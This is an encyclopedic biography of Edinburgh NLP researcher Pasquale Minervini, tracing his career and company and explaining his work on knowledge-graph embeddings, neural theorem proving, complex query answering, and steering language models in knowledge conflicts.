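# Pasquale Minervini: career and research

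## Career, research group and company

Pasquale Minervini is a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Miniml.AI, an Edinburgh company that advises businesses on AI and builds software for them. His early research was on databases of facts and how to fill the gaps in them. Since moving to Edinburgh in 2022, he has worked mostly on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the mistakes they make.

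### From Bari to Edinburgh

Minervini took his doctorate in machine learning at the University of Bari under Nicola Fanizzi. In his curriculum vitae of May 2022, Fanizzi lists him as one of two doctors for whom he was "tutor", the usual Italian word for a doctoral supervisor. Fanizzi calls himself only the de facto co-tutor of an earlier student, Claudia d'Amato, who later became a professor in the same department and wrote regularly with both men. Minervini is first author of three of the ten papers that d'Amato chose as her best and most relevant of the past decade for her own curriculum vitae in April 2022. She may also have helped to supervise him, but joint papers do not establish that, and the supervision record in her curriculum vitae starts only in 2017.

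Fanizzi researched programs that learn to make predictions from logical knowledge bases, chiefly for the Semantic Web, an effort to publish online data that software can interpret. Minervini came to this from a slightly different area. His first entry in the CSAuthors index, *Pasquale Minervini*, is a 2010 paper on whether live machine translation could help software teams in different countries agree on what to build. From 2011 the titles are about ontologies, formal vocabularies that define the classes of things in a domain and how they relate. The recurring difficulty was missing knowledge. For example, a database may list a person without stating whether that person is a student, and a program that treats the missing fact as false can learn incorrect patterns.

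By 2015 he was working on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Bari, located in, Italy). His papers that year were about learning embeddings for these graphs. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, thing or relation, and a program learns these numbers so that it can make useful comparisons with them. Given embeddings for Bari, Italy and "located in", the program can score how likely the triple is to be true even if nobody has entered it in the graph. Researchers call this task link prediction, and he worked on it for years afterwards.

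CSAuthors has a category for doctoral theses but doesn't list Minervini's, so its record lacks the title and exact year. He probably received the degree in about 2015, because he held a postdoctoral post at Bari that year. He then spent 2016 as a postdoc at the INSIGHT Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland. The dates of his early posts come from *Pasquale Minervini*, a short biography on Underline, a platform that hosts recordings of conference talks. The biography doesn't name the city where he worked in Ireland, and INSIGHT has sites at several Irish universities.

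He then worked at University College London (UCL) from 2017 to 2022, rising to Senior Research Fellow. *Pasquale Minervini*, his page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists him in UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence. At UCL he shifted towards text while continuing to work on graphs. IIT Gandhinagar's publication list *pasquale minervini* includes work with Sebastian Riedel, Pontus Stenetorp and Tim Rocktäschel, all well known in machine reading and machine learning. With Riedel alone he wrote about building logical background knowledge into a neural network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With Rocktäschel and others he worked on a shared software framework for machine reading and on a question-answering system that reasons over text much as the logic programming language Prolog does. The work with Riedel and the question-answering system are broadly neuro-symbolic,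 or close to it, meaning that they combine neural networks with logical rules or other explicit symbols.

While Minervini was in London, his team won two of the three tracks of a question-answering competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, and one of his papers won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Underline credits him with several tutorials on explainable AI and on learning from relational data, including four at the AAAI conference.

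### Edinburgh

Minervini joined the School of Informatics at the University of Edinburgh in September 2022 as a faculty member in natural language processing, according to his homepage. He belongs to the Institute for Language, Cognition and Computation, which houses most of the school's language research. He is a Lecturer, the first permanent grade at most British universities and roughly equivalent to an American assistant professor. The university's staff page, *Dr Pasquale Minervini* (2024), listed him with that title in October 2024, and the institute's list of people, *Staff*, still did in June 2026.

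The post involves a good deal of teaching. The University of Edinburgh's *Pasquale Minervini*, an entry from September 2024, lists him as programme director of four undergraduate degrees: artificial intelligence alone, and artificial intelligence with computer science, with mathematics and with software engineering. He also supervises undergraduate and master's projects. He has served as an area chair for the Conference on Language Modeling, overseeing a batch of submissions and their reviewers. In June 2025 he complained on the social network Bluesky that reviewers had not followed up on most of the papers in his batch, and called the situation "dire".

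ChatGPT came out two months after he arrived, and large language models soon took over much of natural language processing. A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and then usually trained further to follow instructions. His publications followed this shift. In the CSAuthors index, his entries for 2023 still include several papers on knowledge graphs, but language models dominate those for 2024. The index lists 29 entries for 2024, compared with two for 2013, and at least 143 from 2010 to 2025.

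That total includes some work twice, because CSAuthors counts a preprint and its conference version as separate items. The work on a method called SparseFit, for example, appears under both 2023 and 2024. Underline credits him with over 60 peer-reviewed papers at leading AI conferences, which is closer to the number of distinct finished works, but that figure is out of date and he has published much since.

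Minervini is often described as an ELLIS Scholar and a GAIL Fellow. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine-learning researchers with local units across Europe. Its Scholars are members at an earlier career stage than its Fellows, and Minervini belongs to the Edinburgh unit. GAIL is the university's Generative AI Laboratory. It describes its Fellows as researchers and academics from across the university with expertise in generative AI, and it lists nearly a hundred of them, including chemists, geoscientists, clinicians and at least one sound artist. The fellowship is therefore membership of an internal network rather than a prize. GAIL gives his interests as knowledge-intensive language processing, relational learning, neuro-symbolic models, and deep learning that is robust and needs little data, a list that would also have fit his years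 in London.

### Grants

The oldest grant in his biography is CLARIFY, which the European Union funded under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Underline calls him its Principal Investigator "on behalf of the University of Edinburgh and UCL", which suggests he led those universities' share of a larger consortium. The medical papers he co-wrote between 2021 and 2023 fit the grant. They are about predicting which patients with early-stage non-small-cell lung cancer will relapse after treatment, at first from clinical records alone and later with estimated genetic information added. The subject is unusual among his publications, but as in his other work, the method uses incomplete records about many connected things to predict a missing entry.

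"Gradient-based Learning of Complex Latent Structures" is a more theoretical project. Its funding comes from the Edinburgh Laboratory for Integrated Artificial Intelligence (ELIAI) and paid for a two-year postdoctoral post. Minervini leads the project, with his Edinburgh colleagues Antonio Vergari and Edoardo Ponti as co-investigators.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the error would change if each of the network's internal numbers moved slightly, then shifts them all in the direction that lowers the error. This works well when small shifts have small effects. A latent structure is something that the training data doesn't supply and the model has to choose for itself on the way to an answer, such as which points in a graph to connect. Because such choices are all or nothing, a slight shift in the numbers usually leaves them unchanged, so the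 gradient is zero and the training program can't tell which way to move the numbers. Occasionally a choice flips, and the error jumps. Minervini had worked on this problem in London, and a paper on estimating useful gradients for such models, with him as first author, was published at AAAI in 2023.

The third project is closest to his present work. In June 2024 the University of Edinburgh (2024) advertised a 36-month postdoctoral post with him, which the Chinese technology company Huawei pays for through a joint laboratory with the university. The project aims to make large language models easier to explain, and more robust and trustworthy on complex reasoning tasks. The central problem in the advertisement is hallucination. A model hallucinates when its output is false or the supplied text does not support it. The advertisement defines hallucinations more narrowly, as fluent sentences that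 are "semantically nonsensical" and often inaccurate. That definition leaves out the most troublesome cases, such as plausible but invented dates and citations. The university suggests exploring remedies such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

In 2025 Minervini advertised for a postdoc to evaluate and improve multimodal foundation models (large general-purpose models that handle more than one kind of input), particularly those that take images together with text. The Generative AI Hub, a British research consortium, pays for the position until 2029. This is a fourth source of funding, though it is not described as a grant of his own.

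### Students and collaborators

When he announced his move, Minervini said he had funding for several doctoral students through a national training centre in natural language processing and the institute's own three-year programme. The members of his group are harder to identify than his co-authors. Vergari and Ponti, whose role in the ELIAI project is on record, are the clearest cases. Ponti, like Minervini, is a Lecturer in Natural Language Processing at Edinburgh, and his interests include models whose parts adapt to the task.

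The younger researchers who publish with Minervini appear mainly as first authors, though the bylines don't show who supervised whom. Giwon Hong led a 2025 paper on how language models learn from examples in their prompt, with Emile van Krieken, Ponti, Nikolay Malkin and Minervini as co-authors (ACL Anthology, *Pasquale Minervini*). Alessio Devoto has worked with him on cutting the memory and computation that models need, partly with Simone Scardapane. Xuanli He and Minervini have written about making models more robust by giving them explanations in plain language. They also co-wrote a 2025 paper on a statistical test for changes in a model's behaviour, with Leo Richter as first author and Matt Kusner as last. Yu Zhao is another regular co-author. In October 2025 Minervini publicised a paper of Zhao's on teaching models to find the right spot on a computer screen, and explained that Zhao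 had done the work during an internship at Microsoft Research.

Aryo Pradipta Gema is first author of a 2025 paper on tasks where language models do worse the longer they reason. The *Minervini, Pasquale* page of ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers, lists Minervini eleventh of the paper's fourteen authors, just after Beatrice Alex, another Edinburgh researcher. On Bluesky, Minervini presented the paper as new research by Anthropic, the American AI company, and named Gema as the lead. The paper's presence in Minervini's list of publications does not show that it came from his own laboratory.

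Minervini claims on his homepage that his group's research has made language models more efficient to train and run, led to new ways of evaluating them, and contributed to several industry products. He does not name the products in the homepage summary.

### Miniml.AI

Minervini describes himself as co-founder and chief technology officer of Miniml.AI on his homepage and Bluesky profile. The firm is a consultancy with headquarters in Edinburgh. The *Miniml* entry in Compare the Cloud's directory of technology suppliers lists the firm's services as AI advice, custom machine-learning development, work with large language models and the automation of office workflows.

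The corporate record almost certainly belongs to the same business, though the match is based on the name, the city and the trade. According to CorpSignals' *Miniml Ltd*, a summary of data from the UK company register, Miniml Ltd was incorporated in Scotland as a private company on 20 November 2023, some fourteen months after Minervini joined the university. Its address is on George Street in central Edinburgh. The company has four directors and three owners, two of whom live in the United Kingdom and one in the United States. Each owner has a stake of at least 25%, so none can hold more than half. CorpSignals does not give their names, so it is unclear who his co-founders are and whether he is one of the three owners.

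Miniml counts as a micro company for accounting purposes, which means it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover below £632,000, a balance sheet below £316,000, and fewer than ten employees. Its last reported current assets were £27,919. That figure is a poor measure of how much work the firm does, since a consultancy needs few assets beyond its people and their laptops, but it does make Miniml a modest sideline compared with the publicly and commercially funded research Minervini runs at the university. The company sells systems built on language models to businesses, and much of his academic work since 2022 has been about when such systems fail.

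## Reasoning over knowledge graphs, 2011 to 2022

Knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) cites figures in which more than 66% of the entries for people in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public graphs, lack a birthplace. A program has to infer some of the missing facts to answer questions that depend on them. Minervini's methods for doing this mostly fall between two older approaches, embeddings and logical rules. Embeddings work well with noisy and incomplete data but produce scores without explaining the scores, while logical rules provide explanations but can fail when a single fact is missing.

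### Similar items and known rules

At Bari, the missing facts were often class memberships, such as whether a person is a student. Minervini worked with d'Amato and Fanizzi on spreading known labels between similar items. In the standard form of this method, the program links similar items and gives each linked pair a weight w(i, j) for how alike items i and j are. Items with known labels keep a score of 1 (student) or 0 (not a student). The program then chooses scores f for the other items to minimise the sum of w(i, j) × (f(i) − f(j))² over all linked pairs.

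At the minimum, each unlabelled item's score is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. A person with a link of weight 2 to a known student and one of weight 1 to a known non-student gets 2/3. The neighbours may also be unlabelled, so a label can spread along a chain of similar items. A missing label never counts as a "no". The weak point is the measure of similarity. Two people who share an employer may well have similar jobs, but knowing they share an employer is little help in guessing their religion.

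Embeddings removed the need to define similarity by hand, but a link predictor that learns only from triples makes no use of what people already know about the relations, such as that "located in" and "situated in" are equivalent, or that "part of" is the inverse of "has part". In 2017 Minervini and four co-authors based in Ireland (Costabello, Muñoz, Nováček and Vandenbussche) published a way to build such knowledge into training by adding a penalty that grows as the embeddings of two equivalent relations move apart. For inverse relations, the penalty depends on how the model computes its scores. TransE, a simple link predictor, treats a relation as a shift, so that subject + relation ≈ object. The inverse relation must shift the object back to the subject, so the penalty pushes the embeddings of the two relations towards being negatives of each other.

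ComplEx represents relations with complex numbers, and the inverse of a relation by its complex conjugate. *Improving Knowledge Graph Embedding Using Simple Constraints* (2018), by another group, found that ComplEx embeddings trained under similar constraints were nearly identical for equivalent relations and nearly conjugate for inverses. In a second 2017 paper, with Demeester, Rocktäschel and Riedel, Minervini handled more general rules. During training, the program searches for inputs on which the model breaks a rule, then adjusts the model to break it less.

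### ConvE and the leaking benchmarks

Most link predictors of the time were shallow. DistMult, for example, multiplies the embeddings of subject, relation and object together number by number and adds up the results. The only way to make such a model more expressive is to lengthen the embeddings, which costs memory for every entity in the graph. With embeddings of 200 numbers, DistMult needs 33 GB for the whole of Freebase. Tim Dettmers, on a research visit to UCL, developed an alternative called ConvE with Minervini, Stenetorp and Riedel. To complete a triple such as (Bari, located in, ?), it works as follows:

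1. It looks up the embeddings of "Bari" and "located in" and folds each list of numbers into a rectangular grid.
2. It stacks the two grids and slides small filters over them, usually three numbers by three. At each position a filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it. This is a convolution, an operation common in image recognition.
3. It flattens the results into one long list, which a learned matrix shrinks back to the length of an embedding.
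4. It multiplies this list number by number with the embedding of each candidate object and adds up the products. A high total means a likely fact.

Folding the lists into grids and stacking them lets the filters mix more of the subject's numbers with the relation's, because the grids touch along a whole edge, while lists laid end to end touch at only one point. Convolution takes up most of the computing time, so ConvE does it once for each subject-relation pair and compares the result with all entities at once. On one dataset, this cut evaluation time from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds.

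Dettmers and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A model scores 1 for ranking the right answer first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the MRR is the average of these scores. On FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase, ConvE had an MRR of 0.325, compared with 0.241 for DistMult and 0.247 for ComplEx. A ConvE model with 0.23 million parameters also had a higher MRR than a DistMult model with 1.89 million, though it was slightly less likely to put the right answer in its top ten.

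ConvE did not outperform the earlier linear models on every dataset, although the textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls it the first nonlinear model to outperform them significantly. On WN18RR, a dataset of relations between word meanings, ConvE scored 0.43, the same as DistMult and slightly below ComplEx. Dettmers and colleagues suggest that depth helps when very many links point to the same entity, such as the United States, which is linked to more than 10,000 people as their birthplace. When they removed the heavily linked entities from a Freebase dataset, DistMult beat ConvE.

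The paper also examined two standard benchmarks, WN18 and FB15k. Toutanova and Chen had pointed out in 2015 that models could infer many of the test answers from inverse relations, and put this leakage at 94% for WN18 and 81% for FB15k. If the training data contains (cat, hypernym, feline), for example, a model can get the test fact (feline, hyponym, cat) simply by reversing the triple. To see how much this mattered, Dettmers and colleagues wrote a program that only detects inverse relations and reverses triples. It scored 0.963 on WN18, above every neural model in their comparison.

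On FB15k the flipping program scored 0.660, slightly above ConvE's 0.657. The abstract calls this state of the art too, but the paper's results no longer support that after a bug fix, since a model called ANALOGY reached 0.725. Still, a program that knew only about mirrored relations was competitive with serious models. The paper recommended that researchers drop both benchmarks, and it introduced WN18RR to replace WN18. The flipping program still scores 0.35 on WN18RR because symmetric relations such as "similar to" remain, while on FB15k-237 it falls to 0.010.

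Mirrored facts still affect results. On one of the datasets in *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026), 97.8% of the queries that link predictors consistently solved had a mirror image in the training data, compared with none of the queries that they all failed.

### Neural theorem proving

Unlike ConvE, which gives only a score, a theorem prover gives its reasons as a chain of facts and rules. Prolog finds such chains by working backwards from a goal. For example, the goal might be to show that Bari is located in Italy, using the rule that X is located in Y if X is located in some Z and Z is located in Y. Prolog matches the goal to the rule, then proves the two conditions from the facts that Bari is located in Apulia and Apulia is located in Italy. But if the graph uses "situated in" for one of those facts, the match fails, because Prolog treats the two relations as unrelated symbols.

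Rocktäschel and Riedel dealt with this in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017). Their neural theorem prover compares the embeddings of two symbols and scores the match between 0 and 1, so "situated in" can stand in for "located in" with a slightly lower score. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and a goal gets the score of its best proof. Training hides a known fact and adjusts the embeddings so that the remaining facts prove it and false facts get low scores. The prover can also learn rules if the user supplies templates with the relations left blank, which it fills in during training.

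Soft matching takes a lot of computation. Prolog can abandon a line of proof as soon as two symbols differ, but a neural prover can't, because any two symbols match to some degree. It has to compare each goal with every fact and rule, and Freebase has over 637 million facts. Each rule then creates further goals, with many possible values for Z.

*Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2018) proposed keeping only the highest-scoring proofs. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea into the Greedy Neural Theorem Prover. Only the best proof counts towards the final score, so for each goal the program needs only the fact whose embedding is closest to the goal's, which existing nearest-neighbour software could find quickly. It also tries only rules whose conclusions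 are close to the goal. This second shortcut is a heuristic and can miss a good proof.

The greedy version could train on graphs where the original ran out of memory, and it was often more accurate. On Kinship, a small dataset of family relations, MRR rose from 0.35 to 0.72, or to 0.76 with a more efficient way of learning rules. The greedy version could also use phrases such as "is a neighbouring state to" as relations in its rules, representing each phrase by the average of its word embeddings.

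On FB122, a larger Freebase dataset, the greedy prover scored 0.977 on test facts that follow from logical rules, against 0.887 for plain ComplEx, but did slightly worse than ComplEx on the other test facts. Although it had to learn its rules from the data, it came close to the 0.984 that ComplEx reached on the first group when Minervini's adversarial method supplied the rules. It also matched the best models on WN18, but that result is weak evidence because one of the rules it learned was that X has part Y if Y is part of X. Minervini and his ConvE co-authors had advised against using the dataset because of this kind of leak.

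In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) replaced the search through rules with a small network that generates a few rules for each goal. Given a goal about a grandparent, for example, their Conditional Theorem Prover can produce the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. In its simplest form, the network multiplies the embedding of the goal's relation by learned matrices to get the relations in the rule. On one small dataset, the new prover needed two rules per goal, while the original went through sixty.

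The main test was CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about invented families. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three known relationships and tested on puzzles with up to ten. Most of the ordinary neural networks could solve slightly longer puzzles but then got rapidly worse, while the prover held up much better. The LSTM, an older type of network, also did surprisingly well. The prover had an easier task than a reader would, because it received the relationships as a labelled graph rather than as a story. On standard link prediction it was only slightly better than the greedy prover, and on a medical dataset it scored slightly lower (0.852 against 0.857).

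### Complex Query Decomposition

Link prediction answers one-step questions, but a question such as "Which drugs interact with proteins associated with this disease?" takes two steps, and the graph may lack facts for either. Earlier systems learned to answer such questions from millions of generated examples. *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (2020) showed that a model trained only on single links could answer them. Minervini shared first authorship of the paper with Erik Arakelyan and Daniel Daza, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR in 2021.

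The method, Complex Query Decomposition (CQD), splits the question into single links and uses a link predictor, in this case ComplEx, to score each one between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores with a t-norm, a function that extends the logical "and" to numbers between 0 and 1. The paper uses two t-norms, the product of the scores and their minimum. The table illustrates the method on the drug question, with two proteins, two drugs and made-up link scores.

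| Path | Disease–protein score | Protein–drug score | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein A, drug X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Protein B, drug X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Protein A, drug Y | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Protein B, drug Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.6 |

Each drug gets the score of its best path. Under the product rule, drug X scores higher, 0.45 to 0.42. Under the minimum rule, drug Y scores higher, 0.6 to 0.5, because only the weakest link counts and drug X's very strong first link doesn't raise its score. Neither rule is right in general, so for each type of query the researchers chose whichever did better on held-out data. For questions with "or", CQD uses a function that corresponds to the chosen rule, which for the minimum rule is the maximum.

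A real graph has far too many paths to list, so CQD keeps only the k most promising proteins after the first step, finds the k best drugs for each, and ranks at most k² candidates. If k were 1 in the example, CQD would drop protein B after the first step, and drug X would rank first under both rules. Minervini and his colleagues tried values of k from 4 to 256. They also tested a second search method, which uses gradients to find the best embedding for the unknown protein, whether or not that embedding belongs to an actual protein. This method was less accurate on average, especially for long chains.

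Arakelyan and colleagues tested CQD on nine types of query over FB15k, FB15k-237 and NELL995, a graph that a program had built from web pages. They measured how often a correct answer appeared in the top three. Compared with Query2Box, the strongest earlier system they tested, CQD raised this from 0.484 to 0.680 on FB15k, from 0.268 to 0.290 on FB15k-237 and from 0.306 to 0.375 on NELL995. The abstract reports relative gains of 8% to 40%, but the 40% comes from FB15k, the leaky benchmark, and the gain on its cleaned-up version, FB15k-237, is 8%. The saving in data is more impressive, since CQD learned from about 960,000 examples on FB15k, while its rivals used 65 million.

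CQD also shows its intermediate steps, which can reveal a right answer reached for the wrong reason. For a query about which international organisations include Thomas Aquinas's country of nationality, it ranked four correct answers highest, including NATO and the European Union. It had identified the wrong country, but the answers were still right because that country belonged to the same organisations as Italy, the correct country.

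The original method couldn't handle "not". It also assumed that scores for different relations were comparable, although the link predictor's training doesn't ensure that 0.6 for one relation means the same as 0.6 for another. In *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023), Arakelyan, Minervini and three co-authors added a component that learns to rescale the scores and makes negation possible, with only 0.03% more parameters. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports the new method's MRR as 35.1 out of 100, compared with 34.4 for the previous best method.

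### How complex were the queries?

Minervini later helped show that the field's progress on complex queries was partly an illusion. In *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (2024, presented at ICML 2025), Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues counted how many links a model has to infer in the standard tests. In one example, the model must find actors who performed in a film that was shot in New York and distributed on Blu-ray. This query involves three links, but for Kirsten Dunst, two of them are already in the training data, so the model needs to predict only one.

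Nearly all the test answers require fewer predicted links than the query has steps. On FB15k-237, 98.1% of the answers to two-step queries need only one predicted link, and just 0.1% of the answers to three-step queries need all three. The proportions are similar for most types of query on NELL995. CQD's overall MRR on three-step queries over FB15k-237 was 0.078, but only 0.018 on the few answers that required three predictions. The other methods' scores also dropped sharply.

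To test whether memory of the training data explained the good scores, the researchers made one change to CQD, giving the maximum score to any link already in the training graph. This simple hybrid beat the original in 13 of 14 comparisons and often beat newer, more elaborate neural models. Gregucci and colleagues then built harder benchmarks with equal numbers of answers at each level of difficulty, and scores fell sharply. On queries with three conditions, the MRR of QTO, previously the strongest method on most query types, fell from 0.546 to 0.101. In these tests, CQD had the best scores on FB15k-237 for two and three simultaneous conditions, and the worst for chains of four links.

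The old tests were arguably realistic in one respect, because a working system would already know many of the relevant facts, and ignoring them is wasteful, according to the paper. But the share of missing links came from an arbitrary split of the data, designed for one-step prediction. The old scores are a reasonable guide to how well a system fills one gap in an otherwise known chain, but very weak evidence that it can reason over several gaps. This also applies to the results in Minervini's own prize-winning paper.

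Others have taken up the criticism. *CQD-SHAP* (2025), which adds explanations to CQD, uses the harder benchmarks. *Counting Still Counts* (2025) compares neural models with a method that needs no training, which loosens the conditions of a query and counts the paths that lead to each possible answer. No neural model was consistently better than this method.

### EfficientQA

A program can also store facts as questions and answers. Minervini's team took this approach in EfficientQA, a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Systems had to answer real questions that people had typed into Google, using only information stored in the submitted software (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*). One of the four tracks had no size limit, two limited systems to 6 GiB and 500 MiB respectively, and the fourth rewarded the smallest system that got at least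 25% of the answers right.

Most entrants stored compressed passages from Wikipedia and a model to read them. The team from UCL and Facebook AI, which included Minervini, Patrick Lewis, Riedel and Stenetorp, instead generated question-answer pairs in advance. One model picked out useful passages and likely answers, another wrote questions to fit them, and a full question-answering system checked the results. The final program held 2.3 million pairs. Given a new question, it found the most similar stored one and returned its answer.

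This system won the 500 MiB track on automatic scoring, with 33.4% against 32.1% for the Korean company NAVER. But automatic scoring accepted only answers that matched a reference almost word for word, and NAVER led 42.2% to 39.4% when people judged the answers. The team won more clearly for the smallest system, with a version that used only 40,000 generated pairs. It took up about 29 megabytes and scored 26.8%, while the organisers' smallest qualifying system needed 5.65 gigabytes to reach 28%.

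## How language models find and use facts

A knowledge conflict occurs when the text supplied to a language model contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019. A user might supply a recent article that names Gitega to a model trained mostly on older text that names Bujumbura, in which case the article is right. But the supplied text can also be the outdated source, as when a user gives an old guidebook to a model with newer training data. A model that always follows the supplied text, or always ignores it, will therefore get one of these cases wrong.

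Without intervention, language models mostly follow the text they are given when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that most models relied on their training in fewer than 10% of such conflicts. This suits a company that wants answers from its own documents, but it is dangerous when a document contains mistakes or deliberate misinformation.

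### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Yu Zhao is the lead author of this paper and Minervini the last author. It appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025. Its method, SpARE, steers a model towards either source while the model runs, without further training.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called a hidden state. These numbers are hard to edit usefully because each one helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts the hidden state into a much longer list, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero entries. The entries are called features, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable thing.

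Zhao and colleagues first checked that a conflict leaves a trace inside the model. Simple classifiers could tell from the hidden states whether a passage contradicted the model's training, and they did best in the middle layers. SpARE then works as follows:

1. It gives the model questions with contradictory passages, and sorts the runs by whether the answer came from the passage or from training.
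2. It converts the hidden state at the last token of each prompt into features, and keeps those with the highest mutual information with the choice of source. Mutual information measures how much a feature's strength reveals about which source the model used.
3. It assigns each of these features to the source with which it is stronger on average, and records that average.
4. On a new question, it weakens the features of the unwanted source and strengthens those of the wanted one.

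To steer towards training, for example, SpARE subtracts min(z, c) from each passage feature, where z is the feature's current strength and c is its recorded average. It adds max(m − z, 0) to each training feature, where m is that feature's recorded average. A passage feature with a strength of 3 and an average of 2 loses 2, and a training feature with a strength of 1 and an average of 4 gains 3. These limits stop the edits from pushing passage features below zero or training features above their averages. SpARE converts only the changes back into hidden-state numbers, scales them and adds them to the original hidden state. When the researchers instead rebuilt the whole hidden state from the edited features, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the autoencoder loses information.

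They tested SpARE on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using two sets of questions, NQ-Swap and Macnoise, whose passages contain a substituted answer. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3-8B's answers that exactly matched the wanted answer. Context-aware decoding, one of the competing methods, compares the model's predictions with and without the passage and boosts the words that the passage makes more likely.

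| Dataset and wanted source | No steering | Best rival edit of hidden numbers | Context-aware decoding | Examples in the prompt | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, training | 26.6 | 37.9 | 33.7 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| NQ-Swap, passage | 42.7 | 57.1 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Macnoise, training | 19.0 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 30.7 |
| Macnoise, passage | 69.4 | 88.5 | 78.7 | 51.8 | 92.2 |

SpARE also came first on the other two models, though sometimes narrowly. When steering Gemma-2-9B towards what it had learned in training, SpARE scored 44.1 on NQ-Swap, compared with 43.1 for putting examples in the prompt. Adding the wanted features and removing the unwanted ones both mattered, and adding alone gave worse results than no steering.

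SpARE doesn't determine which source is right, so someone has to decide whether the text about Burundi is a recent article or an old guidebook, and then steer the model toward either the text or what it learned in training. SpARE also needs an autoencoder for that model, and the tests covered only short factual answers.

In September 2026 another group, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, retested SpARE on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. On questions where the model had ignored the passage, SpARE got it to give the passage's answer in 43% to 70% of cases, more than any other existing method in the comparison, so the main result held up. But SpARE also caused errors where there was no conflict, lowering Gemma's accuracy on such NQ-Swap questions from 100% to 77%.

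Zhang and colleagues blame redundant features. In two of Gemma's layers, some single features worked better alone than SpARE's whole selection. Their method edits only features that many other features activate, and in Gemma it edits just eight. It beat SpARE on every model and dataset tested, and kept Gemma's accuracy on the conflict-free NQ-Swap questions at 99%. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores, as SpARE does, is not the best approach.

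Researchers also disagree more broadly about whether sparse autoencoders are good for steering at all. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) reported that prompting and fine-tuning both worked better for getting a model to mention a given concept. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later reported that, with better labels for the features, autoencoders do about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that requires less compute. The evidence for SpARE itself comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable autoencoders for models with 70 billion parameters or more, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the far more capable models of 2026.

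### DeCoRe

In *DeCoRe* (2024), Gema, Jin and colleagues deliberately made a model worse and used that version as a guide to what to avoid. Aryo Gema led the work during an internship at the drug company AstraZeneca, and Minervini was a co-author.

Each layer of a language model contains many attention heads, which move information from some positions in the text to others. A retrieval head is one that carries information from the supplied text into the answer. Earlier researchers had found these heads by hiding a sentence in a long text, asking the model about it, and counting how often each head attended to the very token that the model was copying. DeCoRe switches off the heads with the highest counts, which makes the model more likely to hallucinate. It then runs the normal and the masked model side by side and chooses each next token x from a new distribution:

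p(x) ∝ exp[(1 + α) log p_normal(x) − α log p_masked(x)]

DeCoRe raises a token's score if the normal model gives it a much higher probability than the masked one does. The strength of the contrast, α, is the entropy of the normal model's predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible tokens. When the normal model gives one token nearly all the probability, α is close to zero and DeCoRe changes the predictions little.

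In an example with made-up numbers and only two possible answers, the normal model reads the recent article about Burundi and gives Gitega 45% and Bujumbura 55%. Without its retrieval heads, the model uses the article less, and Gitega drops to 20%. The normal prediction has an entropy of about 0.69, and with that value the formula raises Gitega to about 65%, so the answer changes to the one in the article.

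The main tests used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. On NQ-Swap, accuracy at following the altered passage rose from 60.6% to 66.1% for the smaller model and from 76.1% to 79.8% for the larger one. On MemoTrap, which includes tasks such as ending a famous saying with an unfamiliar word, the smaller model's score rose from 65.9% to 74.1%. Context-aware decoding scored higher on NQ-Swap, at 74.2% and 84.7%, but it needs a separate passage to leave out, so it doesn't apply to tasks like MemoTrap.

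Gema and colleagues write that DeCoRe improved the base models on all the faithfulness tasks, but in their results the smaller model fell from 70.2% to 68.4% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. DeCoRe barely changed how well the models recalled facts without a passage, which makes sense for a method built around retrieval from text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger model's share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 66.5% to 49.1%, mainly because more answers were uninformative. A variant that used the 8-billion-parameter model as the weaker partner raised the share to 78.2%.

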